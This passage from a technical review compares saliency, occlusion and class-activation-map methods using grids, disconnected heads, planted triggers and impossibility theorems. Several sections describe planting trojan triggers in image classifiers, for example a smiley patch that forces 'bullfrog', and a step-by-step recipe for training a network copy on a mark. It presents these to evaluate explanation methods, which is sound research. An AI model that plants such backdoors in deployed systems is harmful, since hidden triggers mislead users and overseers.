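Domeniconi and colleagues tested three deliberately useless maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. One had random values, one was nearly all ones, and one was 0.5 everywhere except for a single 0 and a single 1. The third map got average drop and ADCC scores comparable to those of real CAMs.

Multiplying the photograph by 0.5 only darkens it, so the class probability may not fall. The complexity is 0.5, and the coherency is 1 because the map is the same for every image. If the probability doesn't fall, ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75.

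All three useless maps scored low on ROAD. The version that Domeniconi and colleagues use removes 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the pixels, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. The score is the average difference between the two resulting probabilities. A half-valued map barely ranks the pixels, so the difference is close to zero.

ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, however. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and makes the map look far broader. Its ROAD score stayed at 0.71. They therefore propose ARCC, which replaces the average-drop term in ADCC with ROAD:

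ARCC = 3 / [ 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD ]

ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63 for the broadened map. If the half-valued map had a ROAD score of 0.02, its ARCC would be 0.06.

Finding out which score best identifies good maps required images with known evidence. The images showed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes varied in colour, size, angle and position. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so the background couldn't indicate the class. The networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on test images with new backgrounds.

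Domeniconi and colleagues made maps with ten attribution methods, measured how well each map matched the shape, and correlated the result with each score. ARCC had the highest correlation. When they repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts can be removed one by one, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. Average drop, which is widely used, had the lowest correlation overall.

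This is good evidence against average drop but weaker evidence for ARCC over ROAD. The shapes are often small, which favours a score that rewards compact maps. The match also treats every pixel of the shape as evidence, but a network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map of that corner would then be rated as poor. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes.

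They also used ARCC to compare methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, computing the CAMs at each network's shallowest stage. The table shows some of the averages before any refinement with deeper layers.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG11 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
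| Gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

LayerCAM did better than integrated gradients on ResNet18 but worse on VGG11. One possible reason is that VGG11's first stage has only one convolution, so a map from there shows little more than simple filter responses, while ResNet18's first stage is several layers deep. Within each network, the two methods' standard deviations were between 0.27 and 0.36, larger than the gaps between their averages, so their order probably reverses on many individual photographs. A published ranking therefore can't replace testing the map on the network and image in question.

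## How the methods score when the evidence is known

Researchers can't tell from an ordinary photograph which parts a classifier used, so they build images and networks for which the evidence is known. They join several photographs into a grid, cut the connections between part of an image and the output, or train a network to respond to a mark they have added. They then score gradient saliency, occlusion and class activation maps against the same known evidence. The ranking still changes from test to test, and much of the change comes from differences in how the tests are scored.

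### Grids of four photographs

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele tested attribution methods on 2 by 2 grids of ImageNet photographs, using VGG11 and ResNet-18. The results below come from their 2023 paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, which extended the work to VGG19, ResNet-152 and three other convolutional networks.

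The ordinary grid test joins photographs of four different classes, each of which the network had classified on its own with a confidence of at least 0.99. The network processes the whole grid, 448 by 448 pixels, and gives one score per class. A map for one of the four classes should put its credit in that class's cell:

localisation score = positive attribution in the correct cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

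A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its credit evenly scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues made 500 grids and explained all four classes in each, for a total of 2,000 maps per method. For occlusion, they used a 16-pixel patch at stride 8, which gave 3,025 positions per grid.

Gradient maps computed at the input, gradient times input and integrated gradients all scored close to chance. Their positive values fell outside the correct cell almost as readily as inside it. On VGG19, occlusion localised well on about half of the grids and produced noisy maps on the rest.

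A low score in this test doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, because all four photographs can affect every class score. In one grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners, the occlusion map for one breed also marked the other, and the network probably responded to both. The plain gradient may also score low because Rao and colleagues took its absolute value, which gives a cell credit if changing it would move the class score in either direction. The test does show that a plain gradient map is a poor guide to which of four objects supports a class.

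### Comparing methods at the same depth

Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the short stretch of network after that layer. A gradient map has to explain everything from the pixels onwards. Rao and colleagues argue that comparing the two at their usual layers is unfair. They therefore treated the earlier layers as preprocessing and applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer. (At the hidden layers, occlusion covered squares of 5 by 5 cells at stride 2.)

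At the final layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM. For ResNet-152 this follows mostly from algebra, because all three formulas give the same positive values at a ResNet's last convolutional layer. The plain gradient is uniform there and scores exactly 0.25. VGG19 has several nonlinear layers after its last convolution, so the three formulas can give different values, and their similar scores are an experimental finding.

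The choice of layer mattered more than the choice among these methods. In all seven networks, integrated gradients and gradient times input improved steadily from the input to the final layer, while Grad-CAM scored poorly until close to the final layer. When applied at the input of VGG19, Grad-CAM marked edges in all four photographs, and its median score was below 0.25, the score of a uniform map. Selvaraju and colleagues had seen a similar decline at earlier layers.

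LayerCAM, which weights each cell by its own positive gradients, didn't solve this problem. Its maps were weak and noisy at the input, and about half were poorly localised even at VGG19's final layer. One likely reason is that it discards evidence against the class. Suppose a cell in the wrong photograph activates one channel at 2 with a gradient of +1 and another at 5 with a gradient of −1. HiResCAM gives the cell 2 − 5 = −3, so it doesn't count as evidence for the class. LayerCAM drops the negative term and gives it 2.

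### Cells that cannot affect the output

Rao and colleagues also built a grid in which the location of the evidence is known without guessing what the network used. They ran each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gave each one its own classification head, with no connection to the other three photographs. They put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. A map for the top left head should leave the bottom right corner blank, however similar the two photographs are. They made two maps from each of 1,000 grids, one for each of these corners.

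Gradient maps passed this test almost perfectly, a result that was nearly guaranteed because the gradient is zero wherever a pixel cannot affect the output. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and LayerCAM passed for the same reason. The test also doesn't measure where the credit falls inside the connected photograph, so random noise confined to that cell would score 1. Rao and colleagues therefore describe a high score as necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

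Grad-CAM failed because it assigned importance to the disconnected copy. Suppose one channel's activations add up to 10 in each of the two matching photographs and to 1 in each of the other two. The channel's gradient is a positive number g throughout the connected cell and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all four cells and applies the resulting weight, g/4, everywhere, so its localisation score is 10/22, or 0.45. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, so the disconnected cells contribute nothing and it scores 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same fault when they blocked the lower part of a feature map.

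Occlusion did nearly as well as the gradient methods, and its success is more informative because it has no access to the connections. Covering a disconnected photograph leaves the score unchanged, so errors can arise only where a patch straddles a border. With 16-pixel patches at stride 8, this affects only a strip 8 pixels wide. At ResNet-152's final layer, where each photograph occupies 7 by 7 cells, a 5-cell patch can reach 4 cells into the neighbouring photograph, which fits the slight decline that Rao and colleagues saw at later layers. RISE, which uses random masks, did worse because disconnected pixels often share a mask with pixels that affect the score.

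Cutting every connection is artificial, so Rao and colleagues added a milder version in which the photographs share the convolutional layers but keep separate heads. Receptive fields then cross the borders slightly. The results were much the same.

Relevance propagation also localised strongly on the ordinary grid at all three layers, but only with rules that favour positive contributions. However, when Rao and colleagues added a layer that left every output of the disconnected network unchanged, nearly all the credit under one of these rules moved to photographs that could not affect the score.

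### Scoring the six-pixel maps

The six-pixel classifier, f = min(1, x1 + x2) + x5 × x6, also has disconnected inputs, pixels 3 and 4. The table gives each map's localisation score, which is the share of its credit on the relevant pixels, and its correlation with the complete answer (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1).

| Map | Values | Share of credit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or one-pixel occlusion | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
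| Two-pixel occlusion, stride 1 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| LayerCAM at the hidden layer, plain squares | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM at the hidden layer | 0.67 in every pixel | 0.67 | undefined |

The gradient gets a perfect share even though it misses half of the evidence, because the share falls when credit is misplaced but not when evidence is omitted. Correlation falls in both cases, and two-pixel occlusion scores higher on it than the gradient does. The ranking of these two maps can therefore depend on which score a benchmark uses.

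### What smoothing changes

Rao and colleagues blurred input-level integrated gradients maps with a Gaussian filter. On VGG19, the maps blurred with the widest filter localised better on the ordinary grid than final-layer Grad-CAM did.

Much of the gain from averaging comes from positive and negative values cancelling. Suppose the correct cell contains the values +3, −2, +3, −2 and each of the other three cells contains +2, −3, +2, −3. The localisation score counts only positive values, so it is 6/(6 + 12), or 0.33, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. Averaging within each cell gives +0.5 in the correct one and −0.5 in the others, which raises the score to 1. The raw map already contained this information, but only in the balance of positive and negative values, which an absolute gradient map discards.

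Smoothing also made the method's localisation scores correlate more strongly with Grad-CAM's. Rao and colleagues ranked the maps from each method by localisation score and computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. It rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152, which means that the two methods tended to succeed and fail on the same grids. The correlation does not compare pixel values, so two maps could each place 60 per cent of their credit in the correct cell while marking opposite ends of the same dog.

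The filter used for those figures had a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, which is the width of the image square corresponding to one cell in a ResNet's last grid. So the smoothed map covers the whole network but loses most of the resolution that made a pixel-level map attractive.

Gradient times input gained less. Its correlation with Grad-CAM rose to 0.44 at best on VGG19 and only to 0.18 on ResNet-152. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, a step in ResNets that recentres activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of the products. Their explanation is fairly convincing, because smoothing also brought no systematic improvement in localisation when they tested a version of VGG19 that included this step.

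### Planted triggers

Experimenters can also train a network to depend on a feature they choose. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. For each trigger, they pasted patches of 64 by 64 pixels into one in 3,000 training images and changed the labels. After two epochs of further training, a smiley emoji made the network answer "bullfrog" on 95.8 per cent of test images, and a clownfish made it answer "albatross" on 93.3 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

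They varied the colour of the patches, added noise, placed them at random and blurred their edges, so that the network would not just learn to react to a sharp border. They then ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on 100 images with triggers, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG19. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. The baseline was an edge detector.

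Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient was modestly better on average, as were LIME and three other methods that alter the input. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation did not improve on the edge detector. The comparison included Guided Grad-CAM but not Grad-CAM alone or LayerCAM, so it provides little evidence about class activation maps from early layers.

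This is the strongest result in favour of occlusion, but the setting suited it. The trigger was a compact square covering 8 per cent of the image. Correlation with a solid mask also favours solid, blob-like maps, which occlusion maps resemble more than the scattered dots of gradient maps do. A map that lights only a random tenth of the trigger's pixels would score about 0.30. A uniform blob 96 pixels wide that contains the whole trigger would score 0.63, although more than half of its area lies outside the trigger.

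Casper and colleagues add that occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features. Bansal and colleagues' tests with tennis balls show how strongly its results for small and large features depend on patch size. Occlusion can miss a set of features when they carry redundant evidence, because covering one leaves the others visible. Casper and colleagues also caution that trojans are unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding a real fault.

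For some triggers, the mask may leave out part of the evidence. Two of the four patches worked only on one kind of image. A green star, for example, turned a wallet into an "orangutan" but was not meant to affect other objects. The evidence for "orangutan" is the star and the wallet together, like pixels 5 and 6, so a faithful map that highlighted the wallet would lose points.

### Tests that rank the methods differently

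Gradients score better on another benchmark with planted triggers. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) planted a half-transparent watermark in three datasets and trained ResNet-18 networks to respond to it. To test a map, they replaced the image's highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from a clean copy. If the map has found the watermark, the network should return to its original answer.

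This procedure doesn't need a grey or blurred fill, so it avoids most of the problem of unnatural images. Yang and colleagues also measured trigger recall, the fraction of the trigger's pixels that the map selects. Gradient and integration methods generally did better than the two CAM-based methods, Grad-CAM and FullGrad. SmoothGrad was among the best at locating the trigger.

The two benchmarks conflict less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion because it takes a lot of computation and they doubted its reliability, so they could not confirm or contradict its lead in the other benchmark. They also didn't compare gradients with an edge detector. Their recall score uses only the ranking of the pixels, while correlation also depends on the pixel values, and a few extreme values can dominate a gradient map. Two of their datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, consist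 of small images, on which a coarse Grad-CAM map is unlikely to trace a watermark.

Yang and colleagues found, against their expectations, that a more visible trigger was no easier to locate. The share of training images with the trigger also made little difference. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports that this share did matter. That study planted a patch in CIFAR-10 images at four frequencies and measured how much of the highest-scoring tenth of each map fell inside the patch. The fraction rose as the patch became more common. The results may differ because that study's maps trace a decision back to training images. They may also differ because of how well each network learned the association, since more examples can do little to strengthen a trigger that already works almost every time.

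In medical imaging, *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) used synthetic images with known evidence and measured overlap, the area shared by map and evidence divided by the total area they cover. CAM scored 10.4 out of 100 and Grad-CAM 30.7. Two generative methods, which show how an image would look without the abnormality, scored 87.2 and 91.4. The paper proposes the method that scored 91.4.

Low resolution could account for much of the gap. If a feature 20 pixels wide lies inside a marked area 64 pixels wide, the overlap is 400/4,096, or about 10 per cent, even though the map marks the right place. The generative maps also have a somewhat different target, since they can outline everything that distinguishes two classes, including pixels that a particular classifier ignores.

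The same concern applies to any benchmark that defines the correct evidence from the data alone. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises tests on tabular data for defining the evidence independently of the model, which may not behave as the designer intended. FunnyBirds, which Domeniconi and colleagues used alongside their synthetic shapes to validate metrics, reduces this risk by measuring how the output changes when a beak or a wing is removed. But removing one part at a time is a form of occlusion and can miss redundant parts, so a map that correctly credited them could score lower.

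A method that finds planted objects may fail on subtler evidence. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* reports a negative result for maps of a detector of AI-generated pictures. It limits that conclusion to the detection task, noting that several methods beat a random baseline when the classifier recognises objects. An image generator may leave traces that are not confined to a compact region that a map could highlight.

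### Calibrating the methods on one's own network

None of these rankings can safely be assumed to hold for a new network, a new kind of evidence or a different patch size. A calibration test on one's own network is more useful. It takes some extra training, but the same marked images can be used to test any number of methods.

1. **Choose a mark that resembles the suspected evidence.** For a hospital's stamp on a radiograph, that means small printed characters, not a bright green star. Place it at random. If it always sits in one corner, a map that always highlights that corner will appear to succeed.

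2. **Teach a copy of the network to use the mark.** Add it to a small fraction of training images from many classes, give them all the same target label, and train briefly. Vary the colour and soften the edges, as Casper and colleagues did. Compare the copy's accuracy on clean images with the original's, because a large drop means the calibration describes a substantially different network.

3. **Confirm that the copy uses it.** Run unseen images with the mark, without it, and with a different mark of the same size in the same place. Keep the images on which only the right mark produces the target label. Without the third version, the network might be responding to any pasted object.

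4. **Compute the maps for the target class.** Include the absolute gradient, occlusion at several patch sizes, and LayerCAM or HiResCAM at both an early and a late layer. Add an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image as controls.

5. **Use at least two scores.** One is how often the map's highest point falls on the mark. Another is recall: select as many top pixels as the mark contains and count the fraction that lie on it. Then restore those pixels from the clean image and see whether the original label returns.

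6. **Change the arrangement.** Repeat the test with smaller and larger marks. Then paste two copies of the mark far apart, which usually creates redundant evidence without further training. Check this by removing each copy alone and then both.

The size of the mark determines how well a method would score by chance and which settings have a fair opportunity to find the mark. This table is for a 224-pixel image. Its last column gives the smallest patch that is certain to cover the whole mark at some position, when the stride is half the patch width and the mark is away from the image's borders.

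| Width of mark | Share of image, and chance score | Area in cells, 56 × 56 grid | Area in cells, 7 × 7 grid | Patch certain to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.5% | 16 | 0.25 | 30 pixels |
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 64 | 1 | 62 pixels |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 256 | 4 | 126 pixels |

Occlusion with a patch smaller than the mark may still locate it, since hiding part of the mark can be enough to lower the score. Coarse maps also need some tolerance, because if a mark fills a quarter of a cell, the map's highest point can be in the right cell and still miss the mark by several pixels. It is fairer to report the hit rate both without a margin and with a margin of half a cell or half a patch.

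About 100 images are enough to separate a good method from a useless one, but not to rank two similar methods. The standard error with 100 images is 5 percentage points when the true hit rate is 50 per cent. Running every method on the same images helps, because evaluators can then count the images on which one method succeeded and another failed.

Comparing many maps can also reveal a consistent location that is hard to see in single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and compares the rankings of three models across a whole dataset. It then uses permutation tests to estimate how likely such a result would be by chance. The method suits marks that keep the same position, such as a scanner's label, so it needs a different set of images from the one above, where the marks are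 placed randomly.

Investigators should use these results to choose the settings before they examine the real case. If LayerCAM at the early layer finds 32-pixel marks on 90 of 100 images but 16-pixel marks on only 20, a blank corner in its map is weak evidence that the classifier ignored a small stamp there. If occlusion reliably finds a single stamp but fails when there are two copies, the test on the real image should cover both corners at once.

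## Checking whether the methods agree

Once a calibration test has settled the patch size, layer and other settings, the next step is to compare the methods' maps of the real image. Two heatmaps can look alike just because both are smooth or because the subject sits in the middle of the frame, so comparing them by eye, as people often do, can be misleading. A useful comparison needs a common grid, a measure of agreement, and an estimate of how much agreement to expect by chance.

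### Putting the maps on a common grid

The procedure has five steps.

1. Give every method the same preprocessed image, and explain the same class with the same score, preferably the logit. Check that each program gets the same logit for the unaltered image. If the numbers differ, one of them is probably cropping or normalising the image differently.
2. Put the maps on one sign convention, with positive values for evidence in favour of the class.
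3. Average the finer maps down to the coarsest grid.
4. Calculate the rank correlation, the overlap of the top cells and the distance between the peaks.
5. Repeat the calculation with maps that have no reason to agree.

A gradient's sign only shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, so it can't be compared directly with the sign of an occlusion value. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value minus the fill value, then summing over the colour channels, estimates how far the score would fall if the fill replaced that pixel. This estimate has the same meaning as an occlusion value. HiResCAM keeps its signs, but LayerCAM has no negative values, so negative occlusion values should be set to zero before comparing them with LayerCAM.

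In a 224-pixel image, each cell of a 28 by 28 grid covers 8 by 8 pixels. A gradient map needs averaging over the 64 pixels in each cell, and a 56 by 56 LayerCAM map needs averaging over 2 by 2 blocks. For occlusion with 16-pixel patches at stride 8, each cell gets the average score of the patches that cover it (four, except at the borders). Enlarging the coarse map instead would add no information, and its correlation with another map would partly reflect the interpolation.

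### Measuring agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the cells, including the many unimportant ones. The overlap ratio looks only at the top cells:

overlap = cells in both top sets / cells in at least one top set

The distance between the two highest cells is easy to understand, but a single extreme value can change it. Bansal and colleagues also correlated histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in a map. This correlation responds to shape as well as position.

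The top 10 per cent of a 28 by 28 grid is 78 of its 784 cells. Two random sets of 78 cells share 78 × 78 / 784 = 7.8 cells on average, so their expected overlap is about 7.8 / (156 − 7.8) = 0.05. If the maps share 40 cells, their overlap is 40 / (156 − 40) = 0.34. Two random points in the image are about 117 pixels apart on average.

The overlap ratio is less precise on coarser grids. On a 7 by 7 grid, the top 10 per cent is five cells, so the ratio can only be 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 or 1.

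Two smooth maps can reach an overlap of 0.34 by chance, even though the overlap expected by chance is only 0.05. This would almost never happen if each map's top cells were scattered, but suppose they form a solid 9 by 9 square. If both squares are placed at random on the 28 by 28 grid, they share 40 or more cells about 12 per cent of the time. If both lie somewhere in the central 14 by 14 cells, as they might when photographers centre their subject, this rises to about 77 per cent.

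Maps of other images give a more realistic chance level. One can compare an image's gradient map with its own occlusion map and with the occlusion maps of 99 other images, preferably of the same class and with similar framing. If the gradient map agrees best with the image's own occlusion map, the agreement is specific to that image and doesn't come only from both maps being smooth and centred.

The methods may still agree because both trace the objects in the picture, whatever the class. *CASE* (2025) compared each method's maps for a network's top two classes and found that, on VGG, most methods' maps overlapped by more than half. A second control therefore compares the gradient map for "dog" with the LayerCAM map for "teapot" on the same photograph. If they agree as well as the two "dog" maps do, the agreement between the "dog" maps isn't evidence about "dog".

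It also helps to compare each method's maps across repeated runs, for example with a shifted occlusion grid or new random noise in SmoothGrad. If the repeated maps correlate at 0.6 for one method and 0.5 for the other, the highest expected correlation between the two methods is about 0.55, the square root of 0.6 × 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 would then be close to the maximum.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

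Two methods that share part of their calculation can share its errors. Gradient saliency runs a backward pass through every layer to the pixels, and LayerCAM uses gradients from an intermediate layer of that same pass. A flat region between that intermediate layer and the score can therefore leave the same evidence out of both maps.

Occlusion uses only forward passes, so its agreement with gradient saliency or early-layer class activation maps is stronger evidence than agreement between those two. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends comparing gradient maps with integrated gradients or occlusion. Occlusion is the more independent check, because integrated gradients also relies on the model's gradients.

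Even methods that are calculated independently can miss the same evidence. For the six-pixel classifier f = min(1, x1 + x2) + x5 × x6, the gradient, one-pixel occlusion and HiResCAM or LayerCAM at the input all give (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The maps' correlation and overlap are both 1 and their peaks coincide, but they all miss x1 and x2, the redundant pair that contributes half of the score.

Agreement can also follow from the mathematics that methods have in common. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, studied methods with three properties: completeness (the attributions add up to the difference in score from a baseline), a value of zero for any feature that never affects the score, and linearity (the attribution of a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions). For a smooth function, any such method equals

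gradient × (image − baseline) + remainder

The remainder disappears if the function is linear, and the upper bound on its size grows with the function's curvature and the number of inputs. Two such methods are therefore almost guaranteed to agree on a nearly linear classifier, but they can disagree when the curvature is greater. For the term x5 × x6, gradient times input gives each pixel 1, while integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each 0.5.

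*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a classifier. This may be useful for other purposes, but when a classifier has been trained to produce agreement, that agreement is weak evidence that the maps are right. Smoothing is a more common cause of agreement, since it can make the maps of different methods, or even of different classifiers, look alike.

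Consistent explanations also don't show that a prediction is accurate. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* found only weak, non-significant correlations between the consistency of explanations and the size of prediction errors. It also compared maps of the same images across different network designs. For one masking method, the average correlation was near zero, although some images had correlations above 0.5. A few selected examples could therefore wrongly suggest that the maps agree.

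### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often encountered some form of disagreement. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Twenty-four thought that the numerical values from different methods were not directly comparable.

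Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four look at each method's top k features:

- feature agreement, the fraction of top features in common
- rank agreement, the fraction in common and in the same position
- sign agreement, the fraction in common and with the same sign
- signed rank agreement, which requires the same position and sign

The other two measures, rank correlation and the fraction of pairs in the same order, apply to any chosen set of features. The scores expected by chance differ between measures. One comparison, on a dataset about criminal defendants, used the top five of seven features, so random choices would give an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71. Two random orders agree on half of all pairs on average, but their expected rank correlation is zero.

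LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored whole regions of 1,449 photographs to explain a ResNet-18's predictions. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.8977 and a feature agreement of 0.9535. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size may explain the contrast. It probably explains part of it, but LIME and KernelSHAP are also closely related, since both fit a linear model to scores from masked images. Integrated gradients multiplies by the input, while SmoothGrad doesn't. That difference also fits the paper's results on the defendants' data, where the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The experiments didn't include occlusion or class activation maps, so they don't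 show how often the three methods compared here disagree.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people how they resolved disagreements between explanations at work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as choosing the more recent method, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The first two groups make up the headline figure of 86 per cent who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do. When shown conflicting explanations, participants also often chose the one that matched their intuition. This is risky with an image classifier, because people relying on intuition would reject a map that faithfully shows the classifier using a shortcut.

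### Tracing disagreement to hidden choices

Two maps can disagree and both be correct. For the six-pixel classifier, HiResCAM at the hidden layer marks all four pixels that contribute to the score, while one-pixel occlusion marks only the two that lower the score when covered individually.

Sarpong and Commey trace many such differences to five choices, in a survey based on 105 works:

| Choice | Question it settles | Example |
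|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Replacing it with grey or with plausible content |
| Reference | What is the image compared with? | A black or a blurred image |
| Path | How does the calculation get from the reference to the image? | The straight line in integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered images count? | Single patches in occlusion, random masks in RISE |
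| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | The class score in relevance propagation |

Under one proposed protocol for investigating a disagreement between two methods, the user checks that both explain the same output and the same size of feature, compares their value functions and references, and then measures each method's approximation error by running it with more samples or steps. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

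Their guiding principle is stricter, and it goes too far. Under it, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution. But a difference between two known calculations can reveal how the model behaves. If the classifier were linear, summing the gradient times (pixel − fill) over a patch would give exactly the patch's occlusion value. Any gap between the two beyond rounding therefore shows that the classifier isn't linear over the change from the original pixels to the fill.

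In the six-pixel example, the gradient underestimates the effect of covering the redundant pair and overestimates the effect of covering the joint pair. Whether the gradient's estimate is too low or too high is therefore a clue to how the pieces of evidence interact. This comparison is also worth making on photographs, since it needs no new runs once the gradient and occlusion maps exist.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

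Some of the disagreement reflects limits on what anyone can learn from an attribution, whatever the method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a person who sees only the attribution can infer how the score responds when a feature changes. For example, the person might want to know whether the score would change if a watermark pixel were slightly brighter or darker.

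A test for this has two success rates. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting dependence when it exists, and specificity is the probability of reporting none when there is none. Both refer to the worst case over all the models under consideration. Ignoring the model and tossing a coin gives rates that add up to 1. The theorem is that, for any test based only on the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

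The result depends on several conditions:

- The method is complete, with the average score on the baseline as its starting point.
- The method is linear. If the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary over a continuous range around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
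- The possible models include ones with the behaviour in question near the image and simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

To see why, suppose an image has one pixel with brightness 0.8 and the baseline is black. All three functions below score 0 at black and 1 at 0.8, so any complete method gives the pixel an attribution of 1.

| Score as a function of brightness x | Attribution | Gradient at 0.8 |
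|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2x) | 1 | 0 |
| 1.25x | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then falling steadily to 1 at 0.8 | 1 | −1.67 |

Brightening the pixel slightly leaves the first score unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third. The attribution is the same in each case because it depends on the distant baseline. The gradient distinguishes the three cases, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always can if the change is small enough, but it can't show what would happen if the pixel became black.

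The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, ordinary occlusion or Grad-CAM, because none of them is complete in general. Still, occlusion with a black fill would also give 1 for all three functions, so it has the same ambiguity in this example. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what one can infer from its values. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties at once, which is a different result.

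Because the worst case may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images (digits, clothing and CIFAR-10) and changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, as did the simpler methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME). On tabular data, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. The image result gives serious reason for caution about reading single pixels, but it is weaker evidence about regions, because one pixel usually has a very small effect.

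They propose deciding on the question first, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For a watermark of ten pixels, they consider changes of up to 5 per cent in each pixel and ask whether the output can change by more than 1 per cent, assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. About 20,000 runs would detect such a dependence over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. So many runs are needed because the guarantee also covers a model that responds only to a rare combination of all ten values. Covering the watermark takes one extra run, but shows only whether that particular replacement changes the output.

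### Later results and replies

Other researchers have questioned the conditions of the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues or proved related limits. Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual requirements for attributions are too restrictive. They keep linearity but drop completeness, and build attributions for complicated functions from those of very simple ones. Their approach falls outside the theorem's conditions, so it doesn't refute the theorem.

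*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributing a score to single features can fail even for very simple functions that contain one group of correlated features, but it has a positive result for attributing scores to groups. In the six-pixel example, giving 1 point each to the pairs (1, 2) and (5, 6) describes the score better than any list of six separate numbers. This is a reason to test whole regions of a photograph, and combinations of regions.

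*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. The proof, verified with the proof checker Lean, depends on there being equally good models that rely on different features. One network might use a hospital's mark in the left corner and another the same mark in the right corner, so the rankings faithful to each network have to differ. This explains why maps can change when a network is retrained, but it doesn't prevent a map from being faithful to one particular network.

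Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) give the most general of these results in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They consider all the functions that fit what a user already knows, including the prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how those functions could classify other inputs. If the classifier could be any differentiable function, its gradient at a single point is not informative, because the function could still do almost anything elsewhere. The result extends to a finite number of explanations, so collecting more maps doesn't solve the problem by itself.

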